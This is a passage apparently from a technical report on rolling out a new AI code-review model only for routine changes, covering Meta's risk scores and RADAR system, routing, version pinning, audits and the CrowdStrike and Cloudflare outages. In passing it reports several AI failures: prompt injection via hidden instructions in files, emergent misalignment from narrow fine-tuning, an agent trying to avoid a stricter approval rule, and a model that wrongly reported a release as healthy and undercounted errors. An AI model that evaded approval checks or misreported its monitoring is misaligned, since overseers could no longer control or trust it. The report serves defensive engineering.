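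A regression of this kind can't read code. It may flag a change that only adds comments, simply because the same file once caused an incident. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, therefore tested language models that read the title, test plan and code of each change. The best of them had trained on Meta's past changes, and the researchers then fine-tuned it on examples of changes that had or had not caused incidents. They compared the models on about 181,000 later changes and 305 incidents:

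| Share of changes stopped | Incidents caught at random | Caught by regression | Caught by best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| Riskiest 10% | 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| Riskiest 50% | 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

The language model also beat the regression in a second part of Meta whose changes it had not trained on. In August 2025, Meta said the score was built on a fine-tuned language model and listed 19 uses for its risk tools. Meta was developing separate models for configuration changes, which are another large source of incidents. A company whose boundary covers only code would miss these changes.

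Stopping the riskiest 10% of changes would still have let through 58% of the incidents in this test. Adams and colleagues give a more favourable illustration, in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents and misses the other 40%.

Meta first tested its models in a major freeze in July 2023, over three days of record traffic. The file-risk model stopped 26% of changes. About a third of these went ahead anyway after their authors gave an accepted reason, and Meta had no major outages. The change-level model ran during the following winter's holiday freezes and stopped 16% of changes. Compared with the previous winter, 42% more changes went out and outages fell by 52%, so outages per change fell by about two thirds. These results are encouraging, but other things may also have changed between the two winters, and no comparison group kept the old rules.

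The score is less stable than a file path. In an early version, a change's risk score rose the longer the change stayed open and the more reviewers joined. Mockus and colleagues proposed using expected values for these measurements so that the score wouldn't keep changing while engineers worked.

Submitters can also change the score. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a randomized trial on 15,794 of the riskiest changes at Meta. Half of the changes got an extra expert reviewer and a warning if the author tried to merge without resolving the risk, though the author could bypass the warning by giving a reason. Compared with changes that followed the normal process, 9.56% more of these ended up below the high-risk threshold, and authors abandoned 13% more. The researchers interpret this as authors making their changes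 safer, which is plausible because reviewers also commented more. But the researchers measured scores, not later incidents, so some authors may have lowered the score without making their changes safer.

The score has two further limits for a split release. It is based only on incidents that someone noticed, so a change that introduces a hidden flaw in login code counts as safe until someone finds the flaw. It is also meant to identify changes that are dangerous in general, whereas the company needs to know where the candidate is worse than the incumbent. The score would make a good boundary only if the candidate's extra misses were concentrated among high-scoring changes, and the company would have to test that.

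### Sorting by source: how RADAR combines the methods

RADAR, Meta's automated review system, uses all four kinds of boundary, starting with the source of the change. Many changes come from *codemods*, tools that make similar edits across many files. Others come from RACER, an AI coding tool that works from *runbooks*, prepared prompts for tasks such as removing unused code.

In the table, a threshold of P20 means that only the 20% of changes with the lowest risk scores qualify for automatic approval.

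| Source | Risk score threshold | AI review of each change | Checks on the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codemod that follows fixed rules | None | No | Engineers approve the codemod once |
| Codemod that uses AI | P20 by default | Yes | Engineers review its configuration |
| RACER runbook | P50 if on an approved list, otherwise P20 | Yes | 60-day record, daily cap, list of banned runbooks |
| Human author | P5 by default | Yes | Suitable role and a place in an on-call rotation |

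RADAR doesn't handle open-source code, code that falls under US financial-reporting law, or code that requires additional reviews. It also excludes human-written changes that contain certain phrases or touch certain files. Parts of Meta can set their own thresholds, and one has relaxed the score threshold for automated changes so far that it effectively relies on the AI reviewer.

The AI reviewer is a language model that reads the change and sorts each part into categories. Safe categories include refactoring that leaves behaviour unchanged, documentation, formatting and added tests. Warning signs include logic errors, large structural changes, performance risks and security flaws. For automatic approval, every part of the change must fall into a safe category and the reviewer's confidence must be at least 8 out of 10. Any warning sign sends the change to a person. This rule would catch the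 line of login code in a documentation change if the model recognizes it. A confidence of 8 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance of being right, so a company that copied the rule would have to measure how often approvals at each confidence level are wrong.

A runbook is eligible only if, over the previous 60 days, it caused no production incidents, had low rates of reverts and rejections by human reviewers, and produced a minimum number of merged changes. If two runbooks make identical edits and one has a history of reverts, RADAR blocks that one and lets the other proceed. The minimum number of changes stops an engineer from escaping a bad record by creating a new runbook. A separate rule, which excludes runbooks with words such as "test" in their names, is easier to evade because someone could rename the runbook.

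A clean record is weak evidence of safety when incidents are rare. In the data that Abreu and colleagues used, about 0.17% of changes caused an incident. A runbook limited to 10 changes a day would make 600 in 60 days, and at that average rate it would have a 36% chance of causing no incidents. A clean record is much stronger evidence for a runbook that makes thousands of changes. RADAR's daily caps, which range from 10 to 2,000 changes per runbook, limit the damage while the evidence accumulates.

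After RADAR approves an automated change, it waits for a set period before merging, and a person can still reject the change during that time. A change written by a person goes through two stages. If it passes the first, it can go out at once, and a person reviews it afterwards. If it also passes the stricter second stage, it needs no human review.

### What RADAR's results show

Adams and colleagues report that the 535,000 changes RADAR has reviewed had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the production incident rate of other changes. These differences are much too large to be due to chance.

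These results don't show that automated review is safer than human review, because RADAR handles changes that Meta selected for being safe. Selecting by risk score alone would produce a large gap in incident rates. In the test by Abreu and colleagues, the safer half of changes contained only 11.5% of the incidents, so its incident rate was about one eighth that of the riskier half, before any difference in how Meta reviewed the two. RADAR's exclusions, source checks and AI reviewer filter the changes further.

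If human review of the same changes would have produced an incident rate one hundredth of the rate for other changes, then RADAR doubled the number of incidents among the changes it handled, even though its rate was one fiftieth. To measure RADAR's effect, Meta would have to assign eligible changes at random to automated or human review. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of random assignment limits their conclusions. They also report that experts examined the incidents, apparently concluding that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. That is the right question to ask, but experts who already know what went wrong may find it hard to judge what a reviewer would have noticed.

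Vercel's closer comparison is between low-risk changes that skipped human review and low-risk changes that people reviewed anyway. Engineers reverted none of the 671 unreviewed changes and 2 of the 513 reviewed ones. Both groups had the same label, which removes much of the difference in risk. But engineers could choose which changes to have reviewed, and may have chosen the ones that worried them. Two reverts are also too few to show a difference in either direction.

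Meta later relaxed a risk threshold from P25 to P50, and Adams and colleagues report that this did not reduce safety. However, the revert and incident figures they give for the relaxed threshold match their totals for all 535,000 changes, so they can't show whether incidents became more common after Meta relaxed the threshold.

The paper also reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, so the figure may mean that human-reviewed changes take 330% longer, which is 4.3 times as long, or that they take 3.3 times as long. The reduction would be about 77% in the first case and about 70% in the second. Either would be a large saving, although changes simple enough for RADAR would probably have closed faster than average under human review too.

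### What leakage costs

Misclassifying a critical change as low-risk is much worse than the reverse, because the weaker reviewer may approve a serious defect. If the company holds back a routine change by mistake, the review takes four minutes longer.

The 2% defect rate assumed earlier may be too low for critical changes, since Meta's models rated changes to core services as riskier than others. At 3%, the 5,000 critical changes a month would include 150 defective ones. Releasing the candidate for everything would then add 9 missed defects a month (150 times 6 percentage points) instead of 6. The table shows how much of that harm returns when the sorting is imperfect:

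| Sorting of critical changes | Defective ones that reach the candidate | Extra misses per month |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 |
| 2% leak at random | 3 | 0.18 |
| 8% leak at random | 12 | 0.72 |
| 40% of the defective ones leak | 60 | 3.6 |
| No split | 150 | 9 |

Random leakage of 2% adds about one missed defect every six months. The 8% row uses the share of security changes that Vercel's classifier labels as low risk.

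In the 40% row, the split loses two fifths of its benefit. The 40% rate comes from an illustration by Adams and colleagues, in which that share of incident-causing changes goes unflagged. The illustration covers all of Meta's code, so the rate may not apply to critical changes at another company. It could also be too low, since the best model in the published test missed 58% at the same setting, which would mean 5.2 extra misses a month.

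Defective changes may well be mislabelled as low-risk more often than sound ones, because the same misunderstanding can cause both the defect and the wrong label. An engineer who believes an edit is a harmless clean-up will describe it that way, and is also likely to have overlooked its effect on the login system.

An overall leakage rate can therefore be misleading. If 2% of all critical changes leak, that is 100 changes a month, but the rate doesn't show how many of them are defective. The company should measure leakage among defective changes by running the sorting rule on the 400 defective critical changes it already has from its test of the candidate. If none leaks, the rule of three puts the leakage rate for such changes below about 0.75%, provided that the 400 resemble future defective changes and the company did not use them to design the sorting rule.

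Spot checks of the released segment are much less informative because critical changes are so rare. If auditors check 300 randomly chosen changes that went to the candidate and find no critical ones, up to 1% of the released segment could still be critical. That is about 950 changes a month, or 19% of all critical changes. To show that leakage is below 2%, the auditors would need to check about 2,850 changes and find no critical ones.

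Mistakes in the other direction reduce the time saved only slightly. If the company wrongly holds back 5% of routine changes, the candidate still reviews 90,250 of them and saves 361,000 minutes a month. That is about 90% of the saving from a full release, compared with 95% for a perfect split. The company can therefore send every doubtful change to the incumbent and still keep most of the saving, as long as doubtful changes are a small share of the total.

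## Keeping the two segments apart in operation

Once the company has assigned a change to a segment, that segment's model has to review it, and the other model must be unable to approve it. The company can enforce this by routing changes to separate models, by setting a single model's permissions, or through the model's training.

### Where to make the split

A router is a program that reads a change's label and sends the change to one of the two models. *ComplianceGate* (Dey, 2026) describes a router for banks and other regulated firms. A small classifier reads each query before any language model does, and the router sends queries containing personal data to models in the customer's own jurisdiction. Each model runs on its own infrastructure, so operators can replace one without affecting the others. With the same separation in the code-review example, an update to the candidate could not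 change how the incumbent reviews payments code.

A router must choose a model before the review begins, which limits what it can prevent. *False Floors* (2026) reports that on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, even a perfect router would reduce harm by at most two percentage points. The malicious instructions arrive in a tool's output after the router has chosen a model. A code reviewer could likewise open a file with hidden instructions halfway through a routine change. Trained routers can also fail on unfamiliar requests. In 91% of the paper's two-model comparisons, the trained router sent every new request to the model that a simple fixed choice would have used. A rule based on file paths avoids this second problem.

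With permissions, one model can review everything but approve only some of it. The candidate could comment on all 100,000 changes a month, but only its approvals of routine changes would count. The company would maintain only one model, but its engineers would have to approve all 5,000 critical changes themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two products with the same model weights but different safeguards, one for general use and one for vetted partners. *Cybersecurity checks* explains that OpenAI approves access to its specialist security models by organization and project.

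The company can combine the two methods. The router chooses the model, and a separate permission check stops the candidate's account from approving any change to protected files, whatever the router did. Anthropic also reports that a permission check stopped an agent that tried to avoid a stricter approval rule.

The remaining option is to *fine-tune* the incumbent, or train it further on a small set of examples. The company would use only routine changes as examples, hoping to speed up documentation reviews without affecting payments reviews. This would be the cheapest option to run, since it needs neither a router nor a second model. But nothing in the training process limits its effects to the kinds of cases in the training data.

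### Why training is the weakest boundary

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

Later work found limits to the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The effect usually appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the task. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping training early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. They also note that the original 20% rate of misaligned answers came from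 eight questions selected after the fact, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), measured rates shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and nobody yet knows why the effects of narrow training spread so widely. The company therefore can't tell from its training data whether the effects will stay in one domain.

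Dubiński and colleagues ran an experiment close to changing a model in only one domain. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. The training confined the bad behaviour to anything connected with the sea, not just fish recipes. A reviewer trained to hurry through documentation might similarly hurry through anything that resembles it, such as a login change with long comments. Standard tests would miss this unless they included such changes.

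A company that trains a reviewer to be quick isn't teaching it to do harm, so these experiments may overstate the risk. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, studied ordinary traits as well as harmful ones. They pushed three models toward each of 24 traits and measured the effect on the other traits, which typically shifted about a quarter as much as the intended one. Fine-tuning for cooperation made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests. The best way to predict the side effects of fine-tuning was to run the same training on other models and measure what happened, which worked much better than asking Claude Opus 5.5 for a forecast.

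Ordinary updates also break cases that the old model handled correctly. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked successive OpenAI models 900 benchmark questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably worse if the share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average instruction-following score rose by 1.9 points, yet 8.3% of the questions became reliably worse. When they shuffled the two models' answers at random, the same procedure found almost no such questions, so sampling noise doesn't explain the result.

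A *negative flip* is a case that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied small open models and examined possible warning signs of such flips, including low confidence and large differences between the two models' outputs. No sign worked best across all tasks and updates. They showed, as a proof of concept, that a system could send high-risk cases back to the old model. However, many of the signs require running both models on every case, so the code-review company would wait for the slower model each time and lose the saving.

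Training can also reduce negative flips directly. *MUSCLE* (2024) used extra training to make new models more compatible with their predecessors, which cut negative flips by about 40% for some updates but only 1 to 5% for others. The method is useful for repairing a candidate, but it leaves too many flips to serve as the boundary between the segments. The company should treat any fine-tuned model as a new candidate and enforce the boundary outside the model.

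### The sequence of controls

Suppose an engineer submits the mixed change described earlier, with 40 lines of documentation and one line of login code. The first seven controls apply to the change itself, and the last three monitor the whole system.

| Control | Failure it prevents | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The server classifies the change from facts the author can't edit | An author relabels a change to get the faster reviewer | Submit a payments change with a documentation title and label |
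| The strictest label wins | One critical line gets through with many routine ones | Add a line of login code to a large documentation change |
| Unclear changes go to the incumbent or a person | A classifier fault releases critical changes | Shut the classifier down, then make it return nonsense |
| Each segment has a pinned model version | A provider replaces the incumbent without notice | Compare the version in each response with the pinned one |
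| The server reclassifies after every edit | An author adds critical code after approval | Get a routine change approved, then add payments code |
| A log records which model decided | Nobody can find the changes that a fault affected | Reconstruct 20 random decisions from the log alone |
| Caps and a delay hold back merging | A fault approves many changes before anyone notices | Submit one more change than the cap allows |
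| People audit random released changes | Leakage continues unseen | Hide known critical changes in the audit sample |
| Each segment has its own alarms | Good results in one segment hide failures in the other | Make one reviewer fail in a rehearsal, then cut off its data |
| Each segment has its own off switch | Stopping one model disrupts both segments | Use each switch at normal working load |

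The company should repeat these tests after every change to the router, because a test passed at launch says nothing about later versions.

### Labelling the change

The server works out the label from the files that the change touches and the account that submitted it. The title, description and tags come from the author, so the server can use them to move a change to the incumbent but never to the candidate. Any edit to the list of critical files, the router or the classifier's instructions should also count as critical. Otherwise, an author could remove the login system from the list, and every later change to that system would go to the candidate.

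The engineer's whole change goes to the old model because it includes the login line. If that line were in a file that wasn't on the list, the routing would depend on the classifier, whose confidence might be low. Dey's router applies its most restrictive label whenever the classifier's confidence is below 80%.

The company also has to check how much of each change the classifier reads. Dey's classifier reads only the first 128 tokens of a query (roughly 100 words), which is enough for a banking question, but the login line in a code change could easily come later. If the classifier didn't read the whole change, the router should treat it as unclear.

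Ordinary code should apply this rule, because language models are unreliable at choosing a fallback. *Lost in the Fallback* (2026) tested models that had to choose either a regular option or a fallback for everything else. In one test, the model received the correct category for each question and got every regular decision right, but it chose the fallback in only 71.1% or 14.8% of the cases that called for it, depending on how the instructions defined the fallback. A classifier that has to pick "routine", "critical" or "unclear" could make the same mistake. It is safer to have the classifier report what it found and the router apply the threshold.

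The router also needs a rule for outages. For AI agents that can take sensitive security actions, OpenAI advises developers to make the system "fail closed", blocking an action when review is unavailable. Ordinary error handling may do the opposite. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examines how software projects replaced AI models that their providers had shut down. In one project, a breed-identification app answered "Golden Retriever" every time after its model disappeared. A similar error handler in the code-review system could label every change as routine.

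If the incumbent goes down, many routers send its work to any model that is still running, which would give all the critical changes to the candidate. Those changes should instead wait until the incumbent is back or go to a person.

The system should also escalate any verdict that it can't read. Xu and Wu found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on following instructions under strict format rules, but only 0.04 points lower under looser ones. Almost all of the decline came from formatting, so an update can break the program that reads a model's verdicts even when the verdicts are no worse.

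### Pinning the model version

Providers often offer an *alias*, a general name such as "gpt-4o" that can point to a newer version over time. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) recommends using the identifier of a fixed version instead and recording it with each run. This matters especially in a split release. If the router called the incumbent by an alias, the provider could redirect the alias to a newer model without any change to the company's code. That model might even be the candidate that failed on critical changes.

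A pinned identifier fixes the model but not everything around it. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that the provider may have changed its infrastructure without notice, though ordinary randomness in the model's output could also explain a single failure. The company should also pin its own prompts, tools and settings, and run a fixed set of known defects through each model every day. This daily check would reveal a large shift but probably miss a small one.

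### How Anthropic's requests reached the wrong servers

A system can classify a case correctly and still send it to the wrong place. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes such a fault, which began on August 5, 2025. Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version with a much longer context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. At first, the fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, increased that share. It reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

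About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The share of users affected was much larger than the share of requests because each user sends many messages. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 50 would have a 33% chance of at least one error. The errors were not independent, however, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that after a server handled one request, follow-up requests were likely to go to the same server. Some users therefore got degraded answers repeatedly, while others noticed nothing.

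Anthropic corrected the routing logic on September 4, a month after the fault began, and gives several reasons for the delay. Its spot checks and canary releases missed the problem, and so did its evaluations, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Two other faults appeared on August 25 and 26 with different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, the company didn't immediately connect them to the load-balancing change. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

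These requests went to the same model on differently configured servers, so the case doesn't show what happens when a weaker model receives critical work. It does show how hard it is to detect a routing fault from the quality of the results. If 0.8% of the code-review company's critical changes went to the candidate, it would receive 40 changes a month and miss about one extra defect every 21 months. Even at 16%, it would miss only about one extra defect a month, so a dashboard of missed defects wouldn't reveal either fault in time.

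A direct check detects misrouted changes much faster. Each model's server can read the label on an incoming change and refuse it if it belongs to the other segment, so the first misrouted change would raise an alarm. This check has to be separate from the router, because otherwise one fault could disable both.

### From review to merge

A router that kept a change's first label would repeat Anthropic's sticky-routing problem. The engineer could submit only the documentation, get the candidate's approval and then add the login line. Meta's RADAR system prevents this by checking only the latest published version of a change. The company can do the same by tying each approval to a digital fingerprint of the exact code, so that any edit cancels the approval.

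The server must reclassify the whole change, including the parts that the latest edit didn't touch. If the engineer later corrects a spelling mistake in the documentation, a classifier given only that correction would label the change routine, even though the change still contains the login line.

The log should contain the fingerprint, the label and the reason for it, the versions of the classifier and the reviewing model, the server that handled the change, and the verdict. It should record the model that actually answered, because a misrouting fault can make that different from the model the router requested. The company can then search the log every day for critical changes that the candidate approved, and there should be none. If the search finds 40, engineers can review only those again instead of the roughly 95,000 changes that the candidate handled that month.

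RADAR also uses daily caps and a waiting period, but the company can't simply copy them. The candidate normally handles about 3,200 changes a day. If the router failed and also sent it every critical change, the total would rise by only about 170, or 5%. That is probably within normal daily variation, so an overall cap would miss the fault. Caps for each change type or automated source would be more useful because they would stop one faulty tool from sending through hundreds of similar changes.

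Delaying merges works against the purpose of the update, because any wait longer than four minutes cancels the time saved on that change. The company could limit the delay to machine-written changes, which no engineer is waiting for. It could also merge human-written changes at once but hold them briefly before they reach customers.

### Estimating leakage from an audit

Critical changes that leak into the released segment carry the wrong label, so people can't find them by searching the log by label. They have to inspect a random sample of the segment instead. They only need to decide whether each change was critical, which is quicker than reviewing it for defects.

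Suppose that in one month the candidate handles 95,190 changes and the incumbent handles 4,810, all of them critical. Auditors draw 2,000 of the candidate's changes at random and find four that should have gone to the incumbent.

1. The error rate in the sample is 4/2,000, or 0.2%.
2. Applied to all 95,190 changes, that rate gives about 190 leaked changes.
3. The estimated leakage is 190/(190 + 4,810), or 3.8% of all critical changes.

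The estimate is rough because it depends on only four cases. The 95% interval for a count of four runs from about 1.1 to 10.2, so the true leakage could be from about 1% to 9%. If leaked changes are as likely to be defective as other critical changes, the central estimate means one extra missed defect every four or five months, and the upper end means one about every seven weeks.

Auditors also make mistakes, which the company can measure by hiding ten known critical changes in the sample. If the auditors recognize only eight, they are probably missing about a fifth of the real ones too, which raises the estimate to about 238 leaked changes, or 4.7% leakage. However, ten planted cases give only a rough idea of the auditors' accuracy.

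At two minutes per change, the audit would take about 67 hours a month. Auditors could find more leaks per hour by concentrating on code that the login and payment systems call. Finding these leaks would help the company improve its sorting rule, but the company shouldn't count them in the leakage estimate as though they came from a random sample.

### Alarms and off switches

AWS's automatic rollback requires at least one alarm, and its *Auto-Rollback Configuration and Monitoring* gives two examples for releasing a new model. One averages errors across the old and new machines, and the other measures response time on the new machines alone. The averaged alarm has the same weakness as the company's overall miss rate. Errors on the old machines can also set it off, and AWS then abandons the release even if the new model is working.

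Both sample alarms treat missing data as healthy. This default is convenient for quiet services, but it makes a segment whose monitoring has failed look the same as one with no problems. The critical segment receives only about one change every ten minutes, and fewer at night, so gaps in its data are normal. To tell a failure from a quiet period, the company can submit a test change with an obvious payments defect every hour and raise an alarm if the incumbent doesn't escalate it. The test checks the router, the model and the log together.

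Alarms for errors and slow responses don't detect wrong approvals, so the company should also track how many changes receive each label. It expects about 167 critical changes a day. If changes arrived independently, the daily count would usually stay within about 25 of that number, so a fall to 100 would suggest that the classifier had started releasing critical changes. Real workloads vary more, especially at weekends, so the company would have to set the limits from its own records.

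Several alarms are better than one because a fault may not produce the error that operators expect. In a case Anthropic describes, Claude was monitoring a production release, checked for only one type of error and reported that all was well. Other errors were accumulating under different names, and once it was clear that there was an incident, Claude undercounted them by a factor of 20.

Each segment also needs its own off switch. Switching off the candidate sends all 100,000 changes a month to the incumbent, 20 times its load under the split. If the company has reduced the incumbent's capacity to save money, the switch will create a long queue while people are dealing with an incident. The company has to rehearse the switch at normal load, because a test with only a few changes wouldn't reveal this problem.

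Switching off the incumbent sends about 167 critical changes a day to human reviewers. At half an hour each, they take more than 80 hours a day to review, which is full-time work for ten or eleven engineers. Few companies have that many reviewers available, so the plan should list which changes can be delayed. Both switches must also stop changes that a model has approved but the system hasn't yet merged.

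### The cost of two versions

Keeping the incumbent roughly doubles the evaluation work. Whenever the company edits a shared prompt or tool, it has to test both models. The incumbent needs testing on routine changes as well as critical ones, because the off switch may send it all changes at any time. The candidate needs occasional tests on critical changes to show whether the company can end the split. With the 1,200 routine and 400 critical cases from the earlier test, each full evaluation takes 3,200 reviews instead of 1,600.

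Running two models also makes patching harder. A new trick for hiding instructions in code may work on both models but need a different fix for each. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* defines a "legacy" model as one that no longer receives updates and may later be retired. A company that keeps such a model for critical changes could add its own filters and instructions, but it couldn't correct the model itself. The two models may also need different code. Newer Claude models, for example, reject some settings that older ones accept.

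If the old model runs on an outside provider's service, the provider will eventually retire it. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to the model fail after that. On November 23, 2026, for example, it announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on January 22, 2027. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialized variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews, though safety or legal concerns can shorten these periods. A fine-tuned model retires with the model it came from. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after the shutdown date. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't face a provider's deadline.

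Many developers miss these deadlines. Kim estimates that 82% of the code changes replacing retired models came after the shutdown date. The share was 89% for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, but only 13% for an OpenAI service that had a year's notice. In a hand-checked sample, 40% of the late changes repaired a live failure, while 45% were planned updates that mentioned no breakage. The projects were public ones on GitHub, and some may not have been in active use, but popular projects were no more likely to be updated on time than obscure ones.

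For a split release, 60 days is a short time to find a replacement. The provider may recommend the same candidate that failed on critical changes, and any other model would have to pass its own non-inferiority test in that segment. If that model is as good as the incumbent and the two share three quarters of their misses, a paired test with a 2-point margin needs about 390 defective critical changes for an 80% chance of passing. Collecting those after the notice arrived would take almost four months, so the company should keep its existing 400 cases in reserve. If no replacement passes before the retirement date, people will have to handle the critical changes, which is one reason to set a split to expire before the incumbent does.

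## How the released segment can still harm the held-back one

Every calculation so far depends on the *independence assumption*, which is that the choice of reviewer for routine changes doesn't affect how well critical ones are reviewed. Under this assumption, if the old model misses 5% of the serious defects in critical code, it will miss 5% whichever model reviews the documentation. Statisticians who design experiments call this "no interference".

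A split release can fail even if the company sorts every change correctly and the candidate model never handles a critical one. Critical code depends on routine code, and engineers divide their time between the two segments. People submitting changes may also rearrange their work to get the faster review, and the same AI agents may write code for both segments.

### Critical code runs on routine code

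A payments service uses shared libraries for dates, logging and text, and reads its settings from configuration files. A change to the date library may count as routine, even though the service uses that library to check whether a customer's card has expired.

The company's test of routine changes could easily fail to show that the candidate misses more of the defects that can break critical code. Suppose 3% of the serious defects in routine changes, or 57 a month, are of this kind. If the candidate is faster because it reads fewer of the surrounding files, it might miss 11% of them instead of 4%, which adds four missed defects a month. Its miss rate for the whole routine segment would rise only from 4% to 4.2%, far too little for a test on 1,200 cases to detect. The split prevents six missed defects a month, so the four additional misses would cancel two thirds of its benefit.

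Two changes can also be harmless separately but harmful together, as happened to the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024. The *sensor* in its Falcon software runs inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine.

CrowdStrike released updates in two ways. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company tested new sensor code automatically and manually, then released it to its own machines, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could also keep chosen machines one or two versions behind. Content updates, small files of patterns for spotting new attacks, had no staged rollout. CrowdStrike executive Adam Meyers told a U.S. House hearing in September 2024 that the company released 10 to 12 of them a day, each to all customers in one session. He said they "had not previously been treated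 as code" because they contained only configuration information.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a sensor version released in February with a new feature for detecting attacks that abuse communication between Windows processes. The feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. Testing didn't expose the mismatch because the test files had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor never looked up that value. The feature passed a stress test in March, and four content updates that used it worked as expected that spring.

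On July 19 CrowdStrike released two more detection rules, one of which specified what the 21st value had to match. That rule passed CrowdStrike's content check, which was written for a sensor that supplied 21 values. On customers' machines, the sensor tried to read the 21st value, which didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Airlines cancelled flights, hospitals postponed procedures, and some emergency call centres stopped working. Withdrawing the file didn't fix the machines that had already crashed. At first somebody had to restart each one and delete the file by hand, and it took ten days to get about 99% of sensors back online.

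The February code caused harm only in combination with the July content file, which used a 21st field that the sensor didn't supply. CrowdStrike trusted the July file partly because four updates in the spring had succeeded, but those updates used wildcards for that field and so couldn't reveal the flaw. Holding machines back on an older sensor didn't necessarily protect them, because the policy delayed only code. The content file reached old and new versions at the same time, and every version from February's onward had the flaw.

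CrowdStrike now checks the number of inputs when it builds the sensor and while the sensor runs. It releases content in stages, starting with its own machines, and customers can decide when each group of machines receives it. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that the sensor can now detect repeated crashes and recover by itself, and that customers can lock machines to a particular content version. But as Meyers pointed out, a machine that gets updates later also lacks the latest information about threats.

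Cloudflare had a similar outage on November 18, 2025. Engineers changed the permissions on a database, which caused a query to return duplicate rows (Cloudflare, 2025). The query generated a file for the company's bot detector, and the duplicates pushed the file from its usual 60 or so entries to more than the limit of 200. The software that handles customers' traffic crashed when it read the file. Websites behind Cloudflare showed error pages for roughly three hours, and many customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page relied on another service that had failed.

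The engineers had been applying the permissions change to one part of the database at a time. This didn't help, because a new file went to the whole network every five minutes. Each file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it, so the network kept failing and recovering, and the engineers at first suspected an attack. Releasing a change in stages therefore offers little protection if its output spreads everywhere at once.

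Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) identifies the same gap CrowdStrike had found. The company released software in stages but sent configuration everywhere within seconds, which also caused a second outage on December 5. By May 2026, Cloudflare had built a system that releases configuration gradually and reverses it automatically if problems appear. Its services now keep using the last good file when they can't read a new one. It has also begun running separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. Free customers get changes first, and the most critical groups get them more slowly.

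Staging works well for crashes, which show up within minutes. It would do much less against a date-library bug that accepts expired cards, because the bug might go unnoticed for months. The code-review company should therefore count the routine changes that touch any file or setting its critical systems use, and record how often a routine change triggers an incident in a critical system. It can remedy the problem by moving those shared files into the held-back segment. If changes to them make up 3% of routine changes, the company would lose 11,400 of the 380,000 minutes it saves each month. It should also run the critical systems' tests on each day's changes together, since testing each change alone could miss a mismatch like CrowdStrike's.

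### More changes for the same reviewers

When review gets faster, people and AI agents may submit more changes, and some of the extra ones will need a human engineer. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) studied open-source projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot Reviewer, which comments on proposed changes but leaves the decision to a human maintainer. Submissions and maintainers' workload both rose sharply after adoption. People later submitted less than before, but the increase in changes from automated accounts lasted. Reviews of human submissions became faster, while changes from automated accounts took longer to merge.

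Other evidence shows how review changes when volume grows, although the growth came from AI-written code rather than faster approval. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its output of merged changes and came close after ten months. Each reviewer then handled about twice as many changes, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without any comment. Reverts and later fixes did not increase, but neither would reflect defects that nobody noticed. In the survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of respondents said that more changes needed review since AI-authored ones became common. AI review may not help reviewers keep up, since *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no correlation between adopting it and having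 less difficulty doing so.

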